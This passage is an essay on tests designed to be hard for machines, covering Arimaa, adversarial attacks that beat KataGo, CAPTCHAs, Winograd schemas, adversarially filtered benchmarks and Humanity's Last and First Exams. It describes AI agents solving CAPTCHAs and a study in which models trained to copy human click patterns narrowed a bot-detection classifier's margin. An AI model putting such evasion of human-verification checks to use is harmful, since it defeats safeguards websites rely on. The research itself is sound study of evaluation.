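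Syed could reply that his forecast concerned the look-ahead programs of his time, and that he had named neural networks and machine learning among the fields that might help. Athénan fits that hope better than Sharp does, but its search belongs to the same minimax family as Deep Blue's, and *Minibal* cites Athénan's record as evidence that "variants of classical search can still lead the field in practice". Cohen-Solal told CNRS News that the method allowed AI to play "in a more human manner", partly because it does not calculate with probabilities as AlphaZero does. Even if he is right, Athénan uses the same method for Clobber and Chinese chess, so the resemblance to human play has little to do with Arimaa. Syed's broad claim was that Arimaa in particular required something like human intelligence. A method that wins at 16 games, most of them not designed to resist computers, gives no reason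 to single out Arimaa.

Game-specific knowledge can still help programs that use general methods. *The 2025 Computer Olympiad* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) reports that Athénan won nine events that year but lost two titles, Connect6 and Outer-Open Gomoku, to MiniZero, another self-taught program. In both games players try to make a line of stones, and MiniZero's programmers had given its network explicit information about threats in games of this kind.

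Arimaa was not among the 14 games in the results for that Olympiad, but *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) includes it in a set of games for testing whether a search algorithm works well in general. Arimaa is useful there because it differs so much from the other games, whether or not people can still beat programs at it.

### Faults that a fixed match misses

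A program can be far stronger than any person and still have a serious weakness. The best evidence comes from KataGo, the self-taught Go program that Wu wrote after Sharp. In *rn-6.3.0 released*, a discussion on a computer Go mailing list, Wu (2020) thought KataGo might be the strongest open-source program on all three common board sizes.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed, so the attacker could play it repeatedly and learn from whatever worked. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at settings well above human strength, though it did not play good Go. In its main strategy, it lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late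 to save the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a member of the team, learned the strategy from the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without help from a computer during play.

These results don't fit on an Elo scale. A 97 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, which would make the attacker by far the strongest Go player in the world. Yet the attacker plays badly against opponents that don't share KataGo's weakness. Because Elo predicts results from the gap between two ratings, it can't represent a cycle in which A reliably beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

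Wu added positions from such attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions taken from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

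Some of the repairs worked against the old attackers, but new attackers defeated every repair. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo had learned to recognise particular examples of the danger, but not the general rule.

The Arimaa Challenge gave people little chance to find a fault like this in Sharp, because each defender had only three games against the program and the public screening beforehand had only 30. With more time, people had found such faults in earlier programs. They had learned to shut in Bomb's elephant and to swindle older versions of Sharp.

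A later match at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, gave the human player more opportunity to look for weaknesses. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports 20 games between the program Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, who has won 15 Dutch championships. The researchers chose a long match partly to give him that opportunity, and they told him that the program would not adapt to his play. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. This is better evidence than nine games split among three people, but 20 games may still be too few, since professionals had been studying superhuman Go programs for years before an automated attacker exposed the ring.

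Researchers can test a program more strictly on a solved game, because they can check its moves against known correct answers. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) do this with Connect Four in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* to study the gap between strong and perfect play. Nobody has solved Arimaa, so researchers can test its programs only against opponents, and the results depend on how hard those opponents look for faults.

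### Language models at the board

Old games are now also used to test language models, which learn mainly from text. A programmer supplies a chess program with the rules, but a language model that receives a written description of a game has to keep track of the board itself, unless the testers help it.

*ChessArena* (2025) had language models play complete games of chess. Maia-1100, a small specialised network that imitates human players with a modest online rating of about 1100, came first and did not lose a game. OpenAI's o3, the best of the language models, came second.

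How the models lost is more informative than their ranking. In fast games, GPT-4.1 lost 38 times when it had to work out the legal moves for itself, and 34 of those losses were forfeits. When the testers gave it a list of legal moves, 12 of its 44 losses were forfeits and the rest were checkmates. The test without the list therefore mostly measured whether the model could follow the rules, while the results with the list depended more on how well it chose its moves. Deep Blue's match had not tested either ability.

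These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Their difficulties also came from their training rather than from a limit of the underlying network. Transformers, the type of network in most language models, can learn to play chess at grandmaster level without search by training on millions of positions that Stockfish has evaluated.

Language models can also help write a game-playing program, which requires a different skill from choosing moves. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tests general algorithms developed in this way against the specialised programs for several games. The version that combined a search with a heuristic evaluation had these win rates:

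| Game and specialised opponent | With 100 simulations | With 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Checkers, Kingsrow | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Othello, Egaroucid | 32.2% | 39.6% |

Sixteen times as much search did not help at chess and barely helped at checkers. The Othello results were much closer but varied widely between runs. Specialised programs have outplayed people at all three games for decades, yet the games still reveal a gap between general and specialised algorithms, and its size differs greatly from game to game.

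Anyone who calls a game beaten therefore needs to specify what kind of system beat it and what help it had. In Arimaa, a specialised program with hand-written knowledge reached the level of the best players in 2015, and a self-taught program later surpassed the state of the art. A test of language models would need its own rules. A model that must choose every move from a description of the rules faces roughly the task Syed set for people. A model that can write and run code could build a program from Wu's published account of Sharp and let that program choose the moves, in which case the match would mainly test the model's programming.

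## Other tests built to be hard for machines

Like Arimaa's designer, others have built tests around a feature they named in advance as hard for machines. These tests include board games, pronoun puzzles and the CAPTCHAs that websites use to keep out automated programs. A machine could pass any of them either by acquiring the ability the designer had in mind or in some other way, but passing is evidence of that ability only in the first case.

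### Chess variants and Octi

Bobby Fischer, a former world chess champion, introduced Chess960 in 1996. It shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements, which makes memorised openings nearly useless. Fischer mainly wanted to spare human players the memorising. According to Juhnke, people also expected the change to trouble computers, but it made hardly any difference because programs found good moves by searching, which worked just as well from a shuffled position.

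Seirawan Chess, which the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan introduced in 2007, gives each side two extra pieces that are almost as powerful as a queen. Seirawan expected computers to struggle with the added complexity, but they stayed ahead of human players. Juhnke thinks the new pieces helped the computers. When people could still compete with chess programs, they tried to exchange queens and lock the pawns together, because a queen can suddenly change the position on the far side of the board.

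Donald Green, a Yale professor, published Octi in 1999 and gave it many possible moves to thwart computers. In 2001 a program beat Green on the small board meant for children, but not on the full board. In 2014 Juhnke thought people could still beat the best programs by building up small advantages before the fighting started.

This is weak evidence that Octi is hard for computers, because so few people had tried to write a strong program. *Computer Octi Tournaments* (Sutton, 2003) records only two entrants for the full game in each of the first three years. Sutton's list of all the programs he knew of, *Computer Octi Players*, has seven entries, including one general game-playing program. In 2002 Jeff Bacher, who later wrote the Arimaa program Clueless, won one section easily because his program searched more deeply than its opponent. Ordinary look-ahead therefore helped despite the number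 of moves. Juhnke doubted that humans would stay ahead if programmers worked seriously on the game.

### Freeling's bet on Havannah

Christian Freeling invented the board game Havannah in 1979. Two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, of which the large board has 271. The winner is the first to complete a ring, a bridge between two corners, or a fork that joins three sides. In late 2002, around the time Arimaa appeared, Freeling published an open letter saying the game was too difficult for computers. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Havannah*, he bet €1,000 that no program would win even one game out of ten against him within ten years.

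The match took place in October 2012, with three programs sharing the ten games. Freeling won 7–3 but lost the bet in the second game, when he resigned against Marcin Ciura's program Lajkonik. Lajkonik had played poorly in the first game, using settings that a tuning program chose based on quick games against another program. Ciura chose the settings for the second game using his intuition and some test positions. igGameCenter, the site that hosted the games, had given the deadline as the summer of 2012, but the programmers received the prize anyway.

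The website MindSports credits Monte Carlo tree search, a method that all three programs used and that was developed after Freeling made his bet in 2002. The method had failed at Arimaa because random moves displaced well-placed pieces. In Havannah, stones never move or leave the board, so random play cannot undo a chain that a player has already built. This probably explains much of the difference in results.

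Havannah and Arimaa both seem to have held out for about a decade, but their designers set very different standards. Freeling required a program to win only one of ten games. A program about 460 Elo points weaker than him would have had about a 7 per cent chance in each game, which is enough for an even chance of winning at least one. An Arimaa program needed to be about 150 points stronger than the defenders for an even chance of the prize. Arimaa would have fallen in 2005, when Bomb won its first game, if Syed had used Freeling's terms, and Havannah would have survived 2012 if Freeling had required a program to win the match.

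### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test of language understanding that consists of paired sentences. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original example. The best-known pair is Levesque's own:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

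A reader sees at once that "it" means the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other. This seems to require common sense, in this case knowing that an object won't fit in a container if it is too big or the container is too small.

The pairing guards against shortcuts. A program that ignores the changed word gives the same answer for both sentences, so it will be right half the time if the examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. For example, a program that always chose the nearer noun would answer "the suitcase" both times. The test's rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

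In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the history of the test, which some of them helped create. A program would score 50 per cent by guessing and would need close to 100 to show human-level ability. At the only formal contest, in 2016, six programs tried 60 pronoun problems and the best scored 58 per cent. Most of the others relied on knowledge their developers had written in for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones.

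Within four years of the contest, programs had nearly reached human accuracy on the standard set of 273 sentences:

| Method | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules with web searches | 2018 | 57.1% |
| GPT-2, a language model with no special training for the task | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, a language model with extra training on pronoun problems | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, a later model with extra training on the much larger WinoGrande collection | 2019 | 90.1% |
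| GPT-3, with no special training for the task | 2020 | 88.3% |
| People, on 143 of the sentences | 2015 | 92.1% |

Levesque had expected programs to draw on stored knowledge and reason with it. In 2019 one such program solved 84 per cent of the sentences when people prepared the input and supplied background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared the sentences. The reasoning worked, but researchers could not automate the steps before it. Language models avoided this obstacle by learning from huge amounts of ordinary text.

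Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the models passed the test without using common sense. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for their choice. When other researchers scored the models more strictly and corrected flaws in the test, performance dropped significantly. A model might also have learned that large objects don't fit into small containers but be able to use that knowledge only to resolve pronouns.

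The evidence is less one-sided than this conclusion suggests. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter tests covered models specially trained for the task, so those tests do not explain GPT-3's score. Flaws in the sentences do not explain it either. Word association could solve 37 of the 273, but a program that solved all of those and guessed the rest would score only about 57 per cent. GPT-3 might have seen some of the sentences during training, since they had been on the web for years. The complaint that language models often give nonsensical answers is about the models of 2022 and is weak evidence about later ones.

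Critics had warned about the test from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis that a prize would attract engineers who would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. He was only partly right, although Kocijan and colleagues say events proved him right. The programs built specifically for such sentences failed in 2016, and the decisive advance came from a general method that was not developed for pronouns.

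They acknowledge that they were wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a computer would have to do the same. Syed made the same mistake with Arimaa when he assumed that a program would need something like human intelligence to beat people at a game they play by recognising patterns and planning.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a short puzzle that people should pass and programs should fail. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed building such puzzles on unsolved problems in artificial intelligence. They argued that either outcome would be useful, since websites would have a working barrier if programs kept failing, and someone would have solved a hard AI problem if a program succeeded.

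This argument requires much less of the test than Syed's or Levesque's did. Any program that reliably reads distorted letters has solved the problem of reading them, whether or not it reads them as people do. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) reports that automated tools could do this with more than 99 per cent accuracy by 2014. However, the argument overlooks the fact that attackers often pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, which defeats the barrier without any progress in AI.

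Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve ten CAPTCHAs each and compared the results with published attacks by programs.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Programs' time | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| Sliding a puzzle piece | 28–30 s | not measured | 5.3 s | 96% |
| Choosing images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
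| Choosing images (hCAPTCHA) | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The table exaggerates the programs' lead on distorted text. The researchers counted how often at least two out of three people agreed, rather than scoring their answers against a key. If differences in capitalisation are ignored, agreement rises to 73–93 per cent. The programs' results also come from other researchers, who may have used easier or harder puzzles.

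The human baseline for CAPTCHAs depends on practice and circumstances, as it did for Arimaa. People took about 27 per cent longer on average to solve a CAPTCHA when it was part of creating an account than when they knew they were in a CAPTCHA study. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a large study of reCAPTCHA, found that people were 35 per cent slower on their first attempt at the checkbox than on their tenth.

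As programs learned to read text and recognise images, designers turned to puzzles that require several steps of reasoning. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) collected 20 types, including sliders, counting tasks and sequences of clicks, on which the best AI agents performed far below people. Nine months later, largely the same researchers reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that such puzzles no longer worked as a barrier. Leading models solved some older puzzles every time, and 80 to 90 per cent of puzzles called Bingo, in which the solver swaps two cells to complete a row. An agent could turn the picture into a grid, list the possible swaps and check each one.

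Liu and colleagues responded with 27 new types of puzzle. These require the solver to combine clues that appear at different times, remember something no longer visible or drag an object to an exact spot. In one failed attempt at a jigsaw, the agent clicked "Submit" without dragging any pieces. Agents solved fewer than 10 per cent of the new puzzles, while people quickly solved nearly all of them.

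These puzzles are the best candidate for a designed test that has stayed hard for machines, but the scores are low partly because the researchers tried out possible types of puzzle on AI models and kept those the models did poorly on. The results date from February 2026, so they are weak evidence about models released since. Some of the failures may come from the software that connects a model to the browser, which developers could improve without improving the model.

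*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten other types of CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 per cent on plain web pages. On the five types that had a harder version, its success rate fell from 98 to 62 per cent. Another test, on eight types, also required a valid sequence of clicks and drags. No model solved more than 45 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88 to 24 per cent, behind two models it had beaten before.

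Such puzzles no longer work as barriers, since an attacker can try again after a failure. Liu and colleagues regard even a 50 per cent success rate as a critical failure for security. The puzzles are still useful as a benchmark, because the eight models' averages on the plain version ranged from 9 to 90 per cent.

A website can also look at how a visitor solves a puzzle. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short tasks to people and three leading AI agents. On two kinds of image CAPTCHA, people and agents were equally successful but clicked the tiles in different patterns. For the 13 tasks on which final scores were statistically alike, the researchers trained a classifier to tell people from agents by how they had worked. Given one person and one agent, it would rate the person as more likely to be human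 about 88 per cent of the time. With final scores alone, the figure was 55 per cent, barely better than guessing.

Training can narrow this gap too. On three of the tasks, the leading agents' behaviour differed from people's by an average of 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. Models that the researchers trained to copy human patterns on those tasks differed by only 0.22, though models trained on a different task differed by 0.66. Three of the four researchers work for the company Proof of Human. If their approach holds up, it could help keep programs out, but it would not measure what programs can do, because an agent could solve every puzzle and still fail.

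### Comparing the cases

| Test | Feature expected to trouble machines | Standard for machines | How long it held | What beat it | Met or bypassed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arimaa | Thousands of moves a turn, slow play | Beat three strong players | 2002–2015 | Selective look-ahead search | Bypassed |
| Chess960 | No stored openings | None set | Made little difference | Ordinary chess search | Bypassed |
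| Seirawan Chess | Extra powerful pieces | None set | Made little difference | Ordinary chess search | Met: programs coped with the complexity |
| Octi | Many moves a turn | None set | People still ahead in 2014 | – | Open |
| Havannah | General difficulty | Win one game in ten | 2002–2012 | Monte Carlo tree search | Freeling's bet named no particular ability |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Need for common sense | Near-human accuracy | 2010–2019 | Large language models | Bypassed, according to Kocijan and colleagues; disputable |
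| Distorted-text CAPTCHAs | Reading warped letters | Solve them reliably | Until 2014 at the latest | Image recognition | Met |
| *Open CaptchaWorld* puzzles | Several steps of visual reasoning | Near-human accuracy | Less than a year | AI agents that can see and use web pages | Met on the puzzles tested |
| Liu and colleagues' puzzles | Memory, timing and precise dragging | Near-human accuracy | Agents below 10% in February 2026 | – | Open |

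None of these tests has withstood many years of serious attempts to beat it. Octi is 27 years old, but hardly anyone has written programs for it. Leading models have attempted the puzzles by Liu and colleagues, but those puzzles are less than a year old. ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that its designers have replaced with harder versions, is a more complicated case.

The table does not show that tests of this kind nearly always fail, because famous tests attract strong programmers and a dramatic defeat makes a test more famous. Juhnke warned that an obscure test can stay unbeaten because nobody tries to beat it. Any of the three new chess variants he was responding to in 2014 could remain unbeaten for decades for this reason, which would not be evidence about what computers can do. Other tests may have failed so quickly that nobody wrote about them, so the missing cases could bias an estimate of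 the failure rate in either direction.

Nine cases would be too few even without this problem. Machines have beaten or coped easily with seven of them. Even if those seven were a random sample and had all failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as low as 65 per cent. The cases are also not independent, because advances in neural networks let machines solve both the pronoun puzzles and several generations of CAPTCHAs.

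## Experiments with questions chosen because models fail them

The designers of Arimaa and the Winograd Schema Challenge each named a feature as hard for machines, then built a test around it. Adversarial filtering doesn't require a theory of what is hard for machines. The designer tries questions on current models and keeps the ones they get wrong. Liu and colleagues used a loose form of this method when they kept the types of CAPTCHA that models did poorly on.

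Choosing questions that models fail almost guarantees that a test will be hard when it is released. A low score may mean that machines lack some skill, but it may also reflect only the quirks of the models used to filter the questions.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to build a test of common sense about everyday events. Each question gives the beginning of a video caption and four possible endings. In one, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. A likely ending is that she sets her fingers on the keys, and an unlikely one is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

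The correct ending usually came from the real caption. People who write wrong endings tend to favour certain words or lengths, and a program can use these patterns to find the answer without understanding the story. Zellers and colleagues therefore had a language model write 1,023 candidate endings for each question, then chose among them.

1. They split the questions at random, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing.
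2. They trained simple programs on the first group to tell real endings from machine-written ones by style alone.
3. In the second group, they replaced wrong endings that the programs recognised easily with candidates that looked more like real ones.
4. They split the questions again and repeated the process until the programs did little better than guessing.
5. They paid people to check the results, and removed gibberish and wrong endings that made better sense than the real one.

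People answered 88 per cent of the finished questions correctly. The best models scored below 60 per cent, and guessing would score 25 per cent. But before the end of the year, BERT, a new language model from Google, scored over 86 per cent.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done it by training and testing it on incomplete versions of the questions.

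| What BERT was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole question | 86.7% |
| The four endings without the beginning | 74.8% |
| The endings without the beginning, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |

BERT could usually pick the right ending without being given the rest of the story, so it must have relied largely on differences between human and machine writing. The filter had removed the clues that simple programs could detect, but not the subtler ones that BERT could. Repeating the process with BERT as the filter did not solve the problem. BERT's accuracy settled at about 75 per cent, because the 2018 language model had not produced enough convincing endings.

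For HellaSwag, the researchers used a better language model, GPT, to write the endings and BERT to filter them. They also added passages from the how-to site WikiHow, with endings two sentences long. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to write something absurd that people noticed but BERT often failed to detect. The filter also made some questions too hard for people, who at first scored only 60 per cent on the video captions. Several rounds of checking removed wrong endings that seemed realistic, which raised their score to 94 per cent.

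People scored 95.6 per cent on the finished HellaSwag test, and BERT scored 47.3. A version of BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6 per cent on HellaSwag, although both tests involve predicting what happens next. BERT had learned to do well on SWAG without acquiring much of the skill that SWAG was meant to measure.

### WinoGrande, Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

WinoGrande (2019) filtered a large collection of pronoun problems modelled on the Winograd schemas. Its algorithm, AFLite, removes whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers then learn from random samples of these lists and predict the answers to the other questions. AFLite removes a question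 if enough classifiers get it right, and repeats the process until a round removes very few questions.

Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, relied on people to find examples that models got wrong. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers wrote examples, saw immediately whether a model had answered correctly, and had an incentive to fool it. They worked against BERT in the first round and a stronger model, RoBERTa, in the second and third. Before each of the later rounds, the researchers trained RoBERTa on the examples already collected.

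Dynabench made this a continuing process in which people write new questions as models improve. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) quote the platform's reasons for abandoning fixed tests, including that "benchmarks saturate" and "researchers overfit on benchmarks".

How long filtered tests stayed hard varied a good deal:

| Test | Best model at release | People | Later score |
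|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | under 60% | 88% | over 86%, the same year |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 47.3% | 95.6% | 93.9%, March 2021 |
| WinoGrande (2019) | 79.1% | 94.0% | 86.6%, March 2021 |

The scores from March 2021 belong to Unicorn, a model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on several common-sense tests. Unicorn came within two points of the human baseline on HellaSwag less than two years after the test was released, but was still about seven points below the baseline on WinoGrande.

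ANLI has no single comparable figure, because its three rounds differ in difficulty. When Phang and colleagues tested models that had not been trained on it, about half did no better than chance on the first round, and most did no better than chance on the other two. The exceptions were the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model than the two the workers had tried to fool.

### Why the first scores are too low

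Keeping only the questions a model fails makes the model look worse than it is, because some of its mistakes are bad luck. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 0.1 chance for each of another 500. On average, it gets half of the thousand right. It fails about 50 of the easier questions and 450 of the harder ones, and the designer keeps those 500 questions.

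By construction, the model's score on the new test is zero. If the same model tries again, it should get 0.9 × 50 = 45 of the easier questions and 0.1 × 450 = 45 of the harder ones. That makes 90 out of 500, or 18 per cent, although nobody has improved the model. In general, if *p* is the model's chance of success on a question,

expected score on a second try = average of *p*(1 − *p*) / average of (1 − *p*)

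with both averages taken over all the original questions. Here that is 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18. The result is zero only if the model never succeeds on any of the questions it might fail.

A retest corrects for bad luck, but the questions are still the ones this model finds hard. Another model that is just as good overall but weak on an unrelated set of questions would find half of the 500 retained questions easy, so it would score 50 per cent where the filter model scores 18. If the two models had the same weaknesses, both would score 18. Real models probably fall in between, since they learn from much the same text. A new model can therefore score well above the old one on a filtered test without being any better.

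### Is a filtered test fair?

Phang and colleagues measured this effect with 18 language models and four existing tests. They filtered the questions with each model in turn, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the questions that remained.

Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly every model, not only the one that did the filtering. Before filtering, most models scored 80 to 90 per cent on MNLI, an inference test. After the strongest model had filtered it, none scored above 45 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

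Filtering hurt the model used as the filter most. Its rank among the 18 models usually fell by several places and never rose. Similarly, RoBERTa scored well below chance on the ANLI rounds whose examples people had written to fool it. The order of the other models also depended on which model was the filter. After strong filtering, scores on the two inference tests lay between about 35 and 45 per cent, so a few lucky answers could move a model up several places.

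Stronger filters also left questions that people agreed on less. Five workers had labelled each question in the inference tests, and the original researchers had accepted any answer that at least three of them gave. Some of the questions they disagreed on may be truly difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. When the workers split three to two, a model could lose a point for giving the same answer as two of the five.

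Bowman and Dahl object to filtering even when the questions are sound. They argue that collecting current models' failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A model that makes as many mistakes as the one used for filtering can still top the ranking if its mistakes are different, because the test contains few questions that would expose them. Filtering can also remove whole skills from a test. If the filter model handles negation well, for instance, few questions about negation will remain, and a later model that handles it badly may not lose any points.

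They would rather have larger tests with more reliable answers, but admit these are expensive. An improvement from 98 to 98.1 per cent removes the same share of errors as one from 80 to 81, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. They optimistically estimate that having ten people label each of 500,000 examples would cost over $1 million.

Zellers and colleagues had already argued the opposite in *HellaSwag*. They thought a fixed test could not keep up with models, so designers should use each generation of models to build the next version. They would consider a task solved only when nobody could build a new version that models fail. They also noted that BERT scored highest on HellaSwag even though they had used BERT to filter it. Other models found the test harder too, including one that scored 59 per cent on SWAG but 33 per cent on HellaSwag.

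BERT's first place is weak evidence that the filter was fair. Its closest competitor, GPT, scored 41.7 per cent, and BERT might have led by much more on questions that another model had filtered. Phang and colleagues compared many models of similar strength, which gave them a better chance of detecting a penalty for the model used as the filter, and they found one. They still consider filtered tests useful if researchers use a variety of models to filter and do not judge difficulty by the filtering model's own score.

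The reply about fixed tests is stronger. SWAG stopped being useful within a year and needed a replacement. Bowman and Dahl allow for this by endorsing occasional competitions that compare several systems by how hard it is to find valid questions that each one fails. The search is the same for every system, so no system is tested on questions chosen only for its own weaknesses.

### Humanity's Last Exam

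Humanity's Last Exam applies the method to expert knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI asked for questions in September 2024, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The public set has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities, and the organisers keep others private to check whether models have just memorised the public ones.

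The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried each question on leading models before accepting it, and rejected it if a model answered correctly. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) attributes the very low early scores to this screening. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives later scores from Scale AI.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% |
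| Early 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% |

Companies' own figures can be much higher. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online list of such figures from There's AI For That, lists 54 per cent for Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It also lists 46.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, almost 11 points more than Scale AI measured, probably because the test conditions differed. That difference is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the top model in Scale AI's results. All these scores predate the leading models of late 2026, which probably do better.

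The rise from 8 to 46 per cent is too large to be mostly an effect of the screening, but the screening probably exaggerates it. The models of early 2025 were tested on questions chosen because models of their generation had failed them. Later models were not used in the screening, and they had some new strengths.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that describes the test, cites a July 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30 per cent of the test's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. If those answers are wrong, a model that answered every question in those subjects correctly would score only about 70 per cent on them.

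Screening by failure tends to collect questions with wrong official answers, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models solve 80 per cent of the other 970. Screening leaves 194 sound questions and, if no model gives the wrong official answer, all 30 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 3 to 13 per cent. If the models could solve 95 per cent of the sound questions, it would rise to 38 per cent. People therefore have to check the remaining questions more carefully as the screening models improve.

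The organisers have since launched HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections and new questions. Despite its errors, the original exam still separated models in May 2026, when Scale AI's published scores ranged from about 4 to 46 per cent. When the first models score near zero on a test, later models' scores have room to spread out.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test designed around questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions about similar skills. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

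To be kept, a new question had to draw at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts, four by each of five models from the spring of 2026. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge and surprising for a model to fail. The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each consisting of an original question and three variations.

This is a much weaker filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If all five models had a 98 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each try, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one error in 20 tries. The test can therefore contain many questions that models nearly always get right, and the initial scores were high. On a single try, the best five of 18 models scored between 96 and 98 per cent. When a model needed only one correct answer in repeated tries, the top twelve all scored at least 99.3 per cent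 (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

On those measures the test was close to saturation when it appeared. Kelly and colleagues therefore use a stricter one, which gives a model credit for a family only if it answers each of the family's four prompts correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers in all. The top five models averaged 85.8 per cent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five grew from about two points to twelve. Scores across all 18 models ranged from 18.6 to 92.4.

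Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 per cent on a single try and 92.4 per cent on the stricter measure. If its errors had fallen at random across all the prompts, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 per cent, of the families, so its errors must cluster in a few families. Kim, Gu and colleagues similarly found that when they varied the details of simple mathematics problems, capable models failed systematically on some versions instead of making occasional random errors.

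The stricter score shows two things that a single try mostly hides: whether a model gives the same correct answer each time, and whether it still does so when the wording or the picture changes slightly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) had already found that consistency does not always rise with ordinary measures of performance, even in models that outperform people.

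The results do not show that people are more reliable than the models. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, which is below the leading models' scores. That average may be a little high, because the researchers kept only original questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly. If people made errors at random and averaged 90.8 per cent, they would get all 16 answers right only about 21 per cent of the time. Their errors probably cluster, which would make the true figure higher, but only a test that also required people to get all 16 right could show whether they would beat GPT-6.2 Astra.

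The choice of filter models may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so questions that are hard for Google's or Anthropic's models had more chances to enter the test. OpenAI models finished first and second. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, as the experiments by Phang and colleagues suggest they might, the filter gave OpenAI a small advantage.

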